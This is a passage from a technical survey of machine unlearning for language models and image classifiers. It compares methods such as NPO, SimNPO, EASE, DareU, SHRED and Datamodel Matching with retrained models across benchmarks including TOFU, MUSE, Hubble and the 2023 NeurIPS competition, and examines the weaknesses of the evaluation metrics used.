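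The researchers were surprised that adding the retain loss also improved forget quality. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives wrong answers in the usual style, as a retrained model does. This is plausible, because a model that can no longer phrase answers normally can get an unusual truth ratio even if it still has the facts.

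The retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the data. On the 50% task, its forget quality was only about 0.001 until Zhang and colleagues gave the retain loss more weight. With larger weights, it exceeded 0.05 on both the 50% and 90% tasks, with model utility above 0.55.

These were the first reasonable results on such large forget sets, but the experiments favoured all the methods. In the main comparison, the researchers scored each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model. They also computed truth ratios on at most 300 questions, so the test did not become more sensitive as the forget set grew to 3,600 questions.

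### What a high forget quality proves

Fan and colleagues later compared NPO with SimNPO on the 5% task, using Llama-2-7B and averaging five runs. Both methods scored well on forget quality and did much worse on the answers that the model should have kept:

| | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L on retain set | Probability of retain-set answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
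| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

SimNPO appears to match retraining almost perfectly on the forget set, with a forget quality of 0.99, but both it and NPO fall well short of the retrained model on the retain set. SimNPO's answers about the remaining authors overlap with the correct ones only about half as much as the retrained model's do, and NPO's overlap even less.

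Little of this damage shows up in model utility. Two of its three question sets concern real authors and general facts, and there NPO raised the probability of the correct answers from about 0.44 to 0.50 and improved the truth ratios. If these scores had stayed at the retrained model's level, NPO's utility would have been 0.54 rather than 0.57. An improvement on real authors is welcome to users, but it is another difference from the retrained model.

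The forget-quality scores are p-values, which make SimNPO's lead over NPO look larger than it is. With 200 questions, NPO's 0.79 and SimNPO's 0.99 correspond to largest gaps of about 0.065 and 0.045 between the truth-ratio distributions, a difference of about four questions in 200.

A test may find no difference only because it had too little data. Suppose that on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, the truth ratio is below 0.5 on 10 questions for the retrained model and on 22 for the unlearned model. A ratio below 0.5 means that the model favours the right answer by more than two to one. If the distributions differ most at this point, the gap is 12/40, or 0.30, and the p-value is 0.054. The unlearned model passes, although it favours the right answer this strongly on more than twice as many questions as the retrained model does. If the 5% task gave the same proportions (50 and 110 questions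 out of 200), the p-value would be less than one in ten million.

At the 5% level, a model can pass the test with a gap of up to 0.30 on 40 questions, about 0.135 on 200, and 0.11 on 300. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher must choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Forget quality does not do this, so a good score is weak evidence of equivalence, especially on the 1% task.

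The test is still useful for rejecting bad methods. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent brought the average truth ratio on the forget set to 0.66, the same as the retrained model's. But its forget quality was about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because the individual ratios were distributed very differently from the retrained model's. The unlearned model had collapsed, and its utility was zero.

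Comparing the same distributions another way can rank the methods differently. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called EASE. On the 5% task, the KL divergence from the retrained model's truth ratios was 0.016 for EASE and 0.268 for SimNPO. But SimNPO had the higher forget quality in their tests, 0.99 against 0.92. A forget quality near 1 therefore does not guarantee a close match even on the truth ratio, the only statistic it uses. A few extreme answers hardly affect forget quality, but KL divergence can be sensitive to them.

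### Different scores on the same task

NPO's results on TOFU also vary a great deal between studies and between models. Each cell below gives forget quality and then model utility.

| Study and model | Task | NPO | SimNPO | Retrained model's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5% | 0.79, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Cong and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5% | 0.68, 0.17 | 0.99, 0.54 | 0.58 |
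| Cong and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0.09, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.79, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Cong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.71 |

On the same model and task, NPO kept nearly all of the model's utility in one study and lost most of it in the other. The retain loss may explain the difference. Cong and colleagues' formula for NPO does not include one, although elsewhere they list NPO among the methods that use the whole retain set. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. SimNPO had better forget quality than NPO on Llama-2-7B but worse on Llama-3.1-8B, so its success in the original paper does not show that it is better in general.

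TOFU's standard questions are also easier than some that a user might ask, because each one concerns either a forgotten author or a remembered one, not both. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al., 2025) argues that small, harmless changes to the questions can reveal damage or surviving information that the original scores miss. Prompts that connect forget and retain material are particularly effective at revealing these problems.

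Cong and colleagues tested a Llama-3.2-1B model after unlearning 1% of the authors. They wrote 232 questions, each about one forgotten and one remembered author, and measured how much each answer overlapped with the facts about each author.

| | Overlap, remembered author | Overlap, forgotten author |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.255 | 0.374 |
| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 |
| SimNPO | 0.251 | 0.365 |
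| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 |
| Retrained | 0.246 | 0.282 |

For the forgotten author, NPO moved the model about two thirds of the way to the retrained model, but it also cut the overlap for the remembered author by a third. SimNPO hardly changed the model. EASE reduced overlap with the forgotten facts below the retrained model's level. The study's combined score is still higher for EASE than for retraining, 0.190 to 0.172, because it rises with every further reduction in that overlap.

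### Errors in both directions on MUSE

MUSE uses several separate measures, so a method can unlearn too much by one and too little by another, as NPO did on the News corpus in Fan and colleagues' tests. The table's first three columns give the benchmark's verbatim and knowledge memorisation scores.

| | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
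| Before unlearning | 58.29 | 62.93 | 54.31 | −98.71 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 37.58 | 108.91 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 39.65 | 72.93 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 53.79 | 0.00 |

NPO pushed word-for-word recall far below the retrained model's level but left most of the knowledge in place. The model's score fell by 6 points on questions about the articles to be forgotten and by 17 on questions about those to be retained. After NPO, the model was much better at answering questions about the articles it should have forgotten than about those it should have retained. NPO trains on the articles and not on the questions, so this is the same weakness as the surviving paraphrases described earlier, on a larger scale.

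The PrivLeak score of 108.91 is close to the maximum. Given the retrained model's AUC of 0.47 on this corpus, it implies an AUC of about 0.98 after NPO, compared with less than 0.01 before. At either value, an attacker can separate the forget-set articles from unseen ones almost perfectly, so NPO gave these articles no protection against an attacker who looks for both unusually familiar and unusually unfamiliar text.

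Cong and colleagues report almost the opposite pattern for NPO on the same corpus. NPO scored 29.14 on verbatim recall, against 20.16 for their retrained model, and 32.90 on knowledge, against 31.70. It therefore left too much word-for-word recall but nearly matched the retrained model on knowledge. However, the PrivLeak scores for NPO and SimNPO match those of Fan and colleagues to two decimal places, while the other scores are very different. Differently trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the rows probably combine results from different runs. The safest conclusion is that NPO did not match retraining on all the measures in either study, and that the direction of its errors depends on the settings.

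NPO falls short of retraining more consistently on the Books corpus. Fan and colleagues found that it reduced word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels to zero, whereas the retrained model scored 14.30. On the encyclopedia that the model was supposed to retain, NPO scored 23.71, compared with 74.50 after retraining. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) reran NPO in *SHRED* and obtained a better score on the retained material, 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was still far below the retrained model's 0.745, although the two models knew the novels about equally well.

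### Aiming at the retrained model's answers

Cong and colleagues give a simple reason why suppression often misses the retrained model. For a question $q$, let $A$ be a set of answers that a method suppresses. Suppose the retrained model would give these answers a total probability of $\rho$, and the method forces the total to at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < \rho$. The two models must then differ by at least

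$$\text{TV}(p_{\text{retrained}}, p_{\text{unlearned}}) \ge \rho - \alpha$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If the retrained model would give "English" and its paraphrases a probability of 0.30 and a method pushes them below 0.05, the distance is at least 0.25. Suppressing only the exact training sentence avoids this error but may leave the paraphrases too probable. A better forget loss cannot remove the dilemma unless it uses some estimate of $\rho$.

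EASE tries to estimate how much each answer owes to the forget set. If the original model gives answer $y$ the probability $p_D$ and the retrained model would give it $p_R$, the correction needed is

$$\Delta(y,q) = \log p_D(y \mid q) - \log p_R(y \mid q)$$

Computing this exactly requires the retrained model, so EASE approximates it with two small assistant models. One learns the forget set and the retain examples most similar to it. The other learns only those similar retain examples. When the system generates text, it subtracts the first assistant's logits from the original model's and adds back the second's:

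$$\ell_{\text{EASE}} = \ell_D - \beta^{-}\ell^{-} + \beta^{+}\ell^{+}$$

If both assistants favour an answer, the two adjustments partly cancel, so an answer that the retain set also supports should survive. If only the first assistant favours it, the answer becomes less likely. Unlike NPO, EASE treats these two kinds of answer differently. Cong and colleagues prove that if the estimated correction is within 0.5 of the true one for every answer, up to a constant, the probability EASE gives each answer is within a factor of about 2.7 of the retrained model's. The theorem does not show that the assistants are accurate enough to meet this condition.

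On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, EASE's forget quality was 0.99, 0.92 and 0.65 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks. Its model utility on TOFU was 0.64, above the retrained model's 0.57 to 0.59. On MUSE News, its knowledge score for the forget set was 32.31, close to the retrained model's 31.70, but its verbatim score of 13.08 was too low and its PrivLeak of 31.10 was far too high to pass.

EASE is a poor fit for a legal duty to delete data, even if its answers are good. The original model remains unchanged, and anyone with access to its weights can switch off the correction. The first assistant has also trained on the examples to be deleted, and the system needs it for every answer.

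Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) change the model itself in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. Their method, DareU, trains a classifier to recognise which contributor's data an answer comes from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the language model for answers the classifier does not trace to the forgotten contributor. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

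One of their examples shows why a low attribution score can be a better objective than low probability. They asked which of an invented author's books most clearly showed the influence of the author's father, a radiologist. The original model gave the title from the training data, and the classifier attributed this answer to the forget set with a score of 0.9998. The retrained model made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", which scored 0.006. A collapsed model repeated the word "keen", which scored 0.28. Minimising the attribution score therefore favours the retrained model's answer over the gibberish that minimising the log-likelihood would favour.

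The comparison of DareU and NPO with retraining uses two tasks, the 10% TOFU task and one in which the model must forget 400 of 8,000 scientific abstracts. Each table cell gives the overlap between the model's output and the correct text, first on the forget set and then on the retain set.

| | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | TOFU, Qwen3-8B | Abstracts, Llama-2-7B | Abstracts, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
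| Before unlearning | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.31, 0.39 |
| DareU | 0.41, 0.80 | 0.47, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.70 | 0.41, 0.66 |
| Retrained | 0.38, 0.92 | 0.38, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.91 | 0.17, 0.85 |

On TOFU, NPO unlearned too much with Llama-2 and too little with Qwen3. DareU was closer to retraining with both models. On the abstracts, DareU kept more of the retain set than NPO did, but its overlap on the forget set was still more than twice the retrained model's.

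Other measures are less favourable to DareU. The average truth ratio for Llama-2 on TOFU was 0.51 before unlearning and 0.67 after retraining. NPO raised it to 0.60 and DareU only to 0.56. On the abstracts, a membership inference attack on the retrained Llama-2 model had an AUC of 0.58. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and higher values mean that the attack is better at identifying the forget set as training data. The AUC was 0.78 after NPO and 0.88 after DareU. On Qwen3 it was nearly 1 after either method. DareU's answers looked more like the retrained model's, but its probabilities could still be used to detect what it had trained on.

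DareU also takes longer than NPO because the model has to generate answers during training. On TOFU with Llama-2, DareU took about 8 minutes, NPO took about 2, and retraining took 20. The time saved over retraining is small at this scale, but it would matter much more if the alternative were repeating pretraining.

### Planting texts in pretraining

TOFU and MUSE do not cover text from pretraining, which a model may have trained on long ago, many times, and among hundreds of billions of other tokens. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with pairs of models that have the same design and train on nearly the same English web text. One model in each pair also trains on texts the researchers planted, such as book passages, biographies, chats and test questions.

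The core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly assigned each text to be planted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed web documents that matched the planted texts to keep these counts accurate. The planted copies make up only 0.016% of the larger corpus. If the two models treat a planted text differently, the planting is almost certainly the cause, and the clean model shows how a model behaves without it.

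Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger corpus. They tried to make it forget half of the book passages and biographies that they had planted 256 times. The other half served as neighbours that the model should keep. The test demands precision because the biographies all follow one template and differ only in details such as names, birthplaces, universities and email addresses.

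The researchers tested RMU and RR, which alter the model's internal representations of the forget set, and SatImp, which weights tokens differently in the loss. They searched over learning rates and other settings for each method, but did not test NPO. None of the three methods brought the model to the clean model's level on the forget set without harming its performance on the neighbouring texts, though SatImp came closest. The researchers first used Wikipedia text as the retain set. When they used the neighbouring texts instead, the general pattern was the same, but RMU and RR did worse.

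The biographies that the random draw left out of training would make a better comparison than the clean model. The clean model was trained on none of the planted biographies, whereas a model retrained without the forgotten half would still have seen the other half 256 times, and so would have learned the template and the typical form of each detail. Wei and colleagues found that models with planted texts gave a higher likelihood even to the left-out biographies, which they attribute to generalisation from the others. Because the draw was random, a properly unlearned model should perform on the forgotten biographies roughly as the original model performs on the left-out ones.

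The test also concerns an extreme case, biographies planted 256 times. A simple membership attack on the larger model identified which of these it had seen with an AUC of 1.0, compared with only 0.54 for biographies planted once. By this measure, the model was nearly indistinguishable from a clean one on the biographies planted once, even before any unlearning. Repeated text, such as a much-copied biography, is harder to unlearn.

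### NPO and SHRED on Hubble

Hu and colleagues tested NPO on the Hubble models in May 2026, alongside their own method, SHRED. SHRED relies on the observation that the informative tokens in a text, such as names and dates, tend to be the ones to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It selects the half of the tokens in each forget-set text with the lowest probability. At those positions, it removes the true token from the original model's predictions and rescales the rest, leaving the predictions at other positions unchanged. It then trains the model to match these adjusted predictions, without using a retain set.

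Unlike NPO, SHRED has a fixed target, so training can stop changing the model once it matches the target. But this target differs from a retrained model because it gives the true token a probability of zero at the selected positions, even where a retrained model could predict it, and takes the probabilities of the other tokens from a model trained on the forget set.

The researchers gave each model the start of a planted text and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

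| | Biographies | Book passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 0.197 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0.176 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.988 | 0.174 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.964 | 0.184 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.835 | 0.226 |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Clean model | 0.119 | 0.169 |

NPO hardly reduced recall of the biographies, while SHRED reduced it to the clean model's level. The methods differ much less on the book passages because the original model could barely recite them.

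SHRED's near-match with the clean model probably means SHRED unlearned too much. A model trained on other biographies would reproduce the fixed words of the template, such as those introducing a birthplace or a university, and this alone should raise its overlap well above 0.119. Hu and colleagues also did not report what happened to neighbouring biographies, which was the main difficulty in the original Hubble test. They measured side effects on Hubble with MMLU, which can't show whether SHRED erased other people's biographies. Every method scored about 0.50, the same as the model before unlearning. MMLU is also an awkward choice for these models because the planted texts include some of its questions.

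NPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than to the method. Hu and colleagues tried five proportions of selected tokens, six batch sizes and three learning rates for SHRED, but do not give the ranges they tried for the other methods. Gradient ascent without a retain loss cut recall to 0.394 without lowering the MMLU score. NPO begins with the same update, so a stronger or longer run could probably have removed much more. When gradient ascent included a retain loss, recall stayed at 0.988. This suggests that the retain loss was too strong, or the training too weak, for the methods that used one.

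### Why NPO did better on TOFU

The same study tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with 10% of the authors to forget. NPO clearly reduced the average probability of the correct answers, to 0.294, while SimNPO left it at 0.663 and SHRED reduced it to 0.055. If the retrained model's figure is close to the 0.15 that Fan and colleagues found for a larger model on the 5% task, NPO unlearned too little and SHRED too much.

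The TOFU and Hubble scores measure different things, which accounts for some of the contrast. A probability falls as soon as unlearning has any effect, but a continuation may not change until some other token becomes more likely than the true one. If the probability of every token in a 20-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.82 to about 0.00004. A model that always writes its most probable token would still produce the same words. NPO might therefore have weakened the Hubble biographies considerably without affecting the recall score.

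The adaptive weight could make this more likely for long texts. In a 150-token biography, lowering each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.74 reduces the weight to about 0.025 when $\beta$ is 0.1. NPO would then barely update the model on that biography, even though every true token would still be the model's most likely prediction. But gradient ascent with a retain loss has no adaptive weight and changed recall even less, so the shrinking weight can't be the main reason for NPO's failure in these runs.

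A TOFU model is also trained on each answer a few times at the end of its training, while a Hubble model is trained on the most repeated biographies 256 times over the course of pretraining. Those biographies may be harder to remove, but the two experiments can't show how much the stage of training matters by itself, because they also differ in the model, the length of the texts, the number of repetitions and the measure used.

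TOFU's fine-tuning also makes the model worse at recalling real facts, and unlearning can partly reverse this, which complicates comparisons of utility. In the results of Hu and colleagues, the retrained model gave correct answers about real authors an average probability of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the model unlearned with SHRED. On the invented authors that the model should have kept, SHRED's average was 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the retrained model. SHRED had higher overall model utility than the retrained model, 0.66 against 0.61, but its results differed from the retrained model's on both sets of questions.

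Individual answers on TOFU can make unlearning look more successful than it is. The invented author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. When prompted for the date, the retrained model output August 12, 1971, the NPO model April 17, 1951, and the SHRED model March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count all three as invented answers and therefore as signs of forgetting. But the NPO and SHRED models gave the correct year and the retrained model did not, so some of the information may have survived unlearning.

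The same study compared the models after a little further training on 40 of the 400 forgotten answers. Feng and colleagues warned in 2025, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, that such tests can teach a model the information they are meant to detect. Hu and colleagues controlled for this by giving the retrained model the same further training. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.05 in the retrained model, 0.15 after SHRED and 0.47 after NPO. The further training alone therefore doesn't explain most of NPO's increase, which presumably came from traces of the original training.

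They report that NPO and RMU had both brought this probability close to zero before the extra training, but in the main comparison it was 0.294 after NPO and 0.823 after RMU. The two experiments must have used different versions of the unlearned models, and the difference in probability is larger than many of the gaps between methods in these tables.

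## Statistical comparisons with many retrained models

### Why one retrained model is a weak yardstick

The benchmarks described so far compare an unlearned model with one retrained model, but models retrained with different random seeds can disagree widely on individual examples. Suppose that half of all retrained models assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct label of a photograph, and the other half assign 0.2. An unlearning method that always produces 0.9 would look perfect or terrible depending on which kind of model the experimenter happened to retrain. A method that always produces 0.55 would match the average exactly, although no retrained model gives that probability.

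The remedy is to unlearn many times, retrain many times and compare the two resulting distributions of models, as the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition requires. A few hundred models are too few to estimate a distribution over millions of weights, so practical tests compare the models' outputs instead, usually one number per example.

### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou and colleagues ran a competition on this basis in autumn 2023 for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The task imitated a privacy request. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, had learned to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups, and people whose photographs made up about 2% of the training set then wanted them deleted. The 1,121 teams submitted code without access to the photographs or the models. The organisers ran each program 512 times, always from the same original model, and compared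 the results with 512 retrained models. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, or 56 seconds each.

For every photograph in the forget set, the organisers recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. They then looked for the rule that best told the 512 unlearned models from the 512 retrained ones. Some rules used a single cut-off. Others used a band between two cut-offs, which works better when one group of values sits tightly inside the other. Each rule has a false positive rate and a false negative rate, and rearranging the inequalities of the guessing game described earlier turns these into an estimate of $\varepsilon$:

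$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

If a rule makes each mistake 20% of the time and $\delta$ is negligible, the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The organisers kept the largest estimate for each photograph, because the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of how well a method has unlearned.

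The organisers then gave each photograph points, which halved with every increase of 0.5 in its $\varepsilon$, and averaged the points over the forget set to get the forgetting score. To penalise lost accuracy, they multiplied this score by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set.

The points system favours uneven methods. A method that matches retraining on half of the photographs and fails completely on the rest gets about half of the maximum score, while one that brings every photograph to an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 gets only a quarter. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but they worried that this would be too pessimistic and found that it barely separated the methods.

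Most of the leading entries first damaged the model and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry called Seif added random noise to the weights. Sebastian reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. Fanchuan pushed the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all age groups, then made its outputs on forget and retain examples less alike. Unlike NPO, four of the seven entries that the organisers analysed never trained on the forget set.

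In later tests with 1,024 models of each kind, several entries beat established methods such as gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. The teams had an advantage because they had spent weeks improving this particular score. Sebastian had the best forgetting score but lost the most to the penalty for damaging the model.

None of the twelve methods compared matched retraining on every photograph. For some photographs, all of them came close to an $\varepsilon$ of 6, roughly the highest value observed. At that level, an observer who makes both kinds of mistake equally often is wrong about once in 400 guesses. The entry called Forget left very few photographs above 4, but even at 4 the observer is wrong less than 2% of the time. Choosing the best rule and scoring it on the same models inflates these estimates slightly. When the organisers scored the rules on fresh models, the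 forgetting scores rose a little and the ranking stayed the same.

Researchers often report only the difference in accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned and the retrained model. This simpler measure would have missed much of the variation between methods in the study, because several had similar accuracy gaps but very different forgetting scores.

The most careful version of the evaluation uses fresh models for each of 20 repetitions, so it needs 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Reusing one set of 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models preserved the ranking. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that checking a method this way defeats its purpose if the check takes far more computation than retraining. A developer could test a method once and then trust it on later requests, but only if its performance carries over to them. On a second dataset, of handwritten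 characters, Sebastian still did well without any adjustment, but the organisers could not find good settings for Fanchuan in a small search.

### Badly unlearned examples behind good averages

Privacy tests that need less computation usually apply one rule to all examples. Suppose that retrained models give the correct label a probability of 0.6 on one photograph and 0.8 on another, while unlearned models give 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The average is 0.7 for both kinds of model, so an attacker who uses a single cut-off learns nothing. An attacker who knows the normal probability for each photograph can recognise the unlearned model from either one.

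*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced such an attack, called U-LiRA. For each example, it fits one bell curve to the outputs of models that have unlearned the example and another to the outputs of models that never saw it. It then checks which curve better fits the output of the model under attack. On image classifiers and on PaLM 2, a language model from Google, U-LiRA was much stronger than the usual attacks. Methods that had seemed to protect privacy did so much less against U-LiRA, and sometimes not at all.

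The average also hid large differences between examples. Several methods made some forgotten examples harder to detect and others easier. Hayes and colleagues attribute this partly to examples being unlearned at different speeds. They tried a simple version of separate stopping times, but it didn't help.

A random forget set will also contain examples that need no unlearning, so any average over the set makes unlearning look more successful than it is. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, estimated how much each training example influenced the model and set aside those with little influence before running leading methods from the competition. This cut the running time by up to about half on image and language tasks, with little change in privacy or accuracy.

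U-LiRA also has a flaw. It tests whether forgotten examples look different from unseen ones, so a ruined model can pass by treating both the same. *Attribute-to-Delete* gives the extreme example of a model whose output never changes. The attack labels every example "unlearned", which is right for the forgotten examples and wrong for the unseen ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as for perfect unlearning. In the paper's experiments, gradient ascent could nearly reach this score by reducing the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The competition's $\varepsilon$ doesn't have this problem because it compares unlearned models with retrained ones on the same example.

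Hayes and colleagues also warn that unlearning can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. Two of the best methods at the time made more than half of the remaining training examples easier to identify as training data. But retraining can have a similar effect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, used retraining as the unlearning method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The share of retained images that an attack correctly identified as training data rose from 80% to 91%. This measure ignores false alarms, so an attack that called every image training data would score 100%. Still, the rise suggests that greater exposure of the retain set is not, by itself, a departure from retraining.

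### Predicting what retraining would produce

The strongest evidence that approximate unlearning can come close to retraining comes from Datamodel Matching, a method *Attribute-to-Delete* introduced in 2024. The method estimates the targets that gradient ascent and NPO lack, then trains the model towards them.

The first step is data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects the model's outputs. The researchers trained 20,000 models on random halves of the training set and recorded their outputs. For each image $x$ and each possible class, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of training examples the model had seen. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated contribution of training example $i$. To predict the output after retraining, they take the current model's output $f_x(\theta)$ and subtract the contributions of the forget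 set:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

If the model's score for "dog" on an image is 4.0, and three forgotten photographs contributed 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1, the predicted score without them is 3.0. The predicted change can be zero or negative for a forgotten image, so the method can leave the model's score on an ordinary example almost unchanged, as retraining would.

The second step fine-tunes the model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to minimise $\left(f_x(\theta) - h(x)\right)^2$, the squared distance between the model's output and the prediction. This loss is lowest when the two match, so an output that has reached its prediction tends to stay there. By contrast, with SCRUB, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the outputs for many examples came close to those of the retrained models and then moved past them.

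The researchers also tested the second step with the true outputs of a retrained model in place of predictions. This version came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training a new model from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do equally well on the forget set. Matching also worked on images outside the fine-tuning sample if the sample contained at least about 4% of the data.

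A small regression experiment helps explain why the forget set has to be in the sample. It used 100 data points in 400 dimensions, with five points to be forgotten. Less than 0.01% of the change that retraining would make lay in directions that the retained points determine. Matching the right answers on retained points alone therefore made almost no progress, while matching them on all points converged quickly. Gradient ascent with a retain loss started well and then diverged.

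### How close it came

To compare distributions, the paper introduced a measure called KLoM, for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each image, the researchers collected the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, sorted each collection into 20 bins and computed the KL divergence between the two histograms:

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{retrained margins at } x \;\|\; \text{unlearned margins at } x\right)$$

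A score of zero means the histograms are identical, and the maximum is about 12 because of how the researchers fill empty bins. Two batches of retrained models compared with each other would also score slightly above zero, because 100 models don't fill the bins evenly.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer ResNet, and a 17-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-18. The forget sets ranged from ten random images to several hundred similar ones. Measured by KLoM, Datamodel Matching came close to full retraining on the forget set, the retain set and unseen images, even at the 95th percentile, which reflects the examples a method handles badly. Gradient ascent and SCRUB often scored worse than the unchanged original model. Datamodel Matching was weakest on the worst-matched retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

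The older methods lowered the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each method, the table uses the settings with the best KLoM on the hardest forget-set images.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Datamodel Matching | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 100 similar images | 88.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 500 images from two contrasting groups | 10.9% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 88.5% |

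In the last row, gradient ascent left the classifier about as accurate as random guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. Datamodel Matching was consistently 1.4 percentage points more accurate than retraining. Removing ten images from 50,000 is very unlikely to cause such an improvement, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers trained or scored the two groups of models.

### The cost of the predictions

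These efficiency figures leave out the compute used to train the 20,000 models behind the predictions. The paper treats that training as a one-time step whose compute is spread over many deletion requests. Each model was trained on half of the data, so together they took about as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. If every deletion saves 95% of the compute for a retraining, the savings match that initial compute after about 10,500 deletions.

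Predictions that took less computation also worked. Unlearning was still effective with 1,000 models, which lowers the break-even point to about 530 deletions. TRAK, a faster attribution method, needs about a thousandth of the original computation, so it would break even after about a dozen deletions. It matched retraining less closely but still beat the older methods. The paper estimates that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much computation as one training run.

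Spreading the computation over many deletion requests assumes that the predictions stay accurate as deletions accumulate. The experiments covered only single requests, and the researchers expect that after many updates the model may drift too far from the one they analysed. They also used KLoM, which requires retrained models, to choose the learning rate and other settings, although they kept the same settings for all forget sets. The results are good evidence that a small classifier can be moved close to its retrained counterparts, but weaker evidence that doing so takes less compute than retraining.

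### Damage to nearby examples

A method that lacks the right targets can also harm examples similar to the forgotten ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work this out for linear regression with one deleted point $x_f$. Each step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the model's error on that point by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. A retained point $x_q$ is affected only through its overlap with $x_f$, and its extra squared error relative to retraining is approximately

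$$c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where $c$ is the same for all retained points. A point with an overlap of 0.9 therefore suffers 81 times as much as one with an overlap of 0.1.

They then deleted half of the "couch" images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and averaged the results over five runs with a 56-layer ResNet. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

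| | All retained images | All test images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 72.1 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 70.8 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning, which uses influence functions to adjust the weights, looks excellent in the first two columns, but the resulting model misclassified a quarter of the retained couches. This barely affects the overall average because those couches are only about 0.5% of the retained images. Gradient ascent had nearly the same accuracy on retained and deleted couches, so it made the model worse at couches in general, damaging its performance on the retained ones without sufficiently unlearning the deleted ones.

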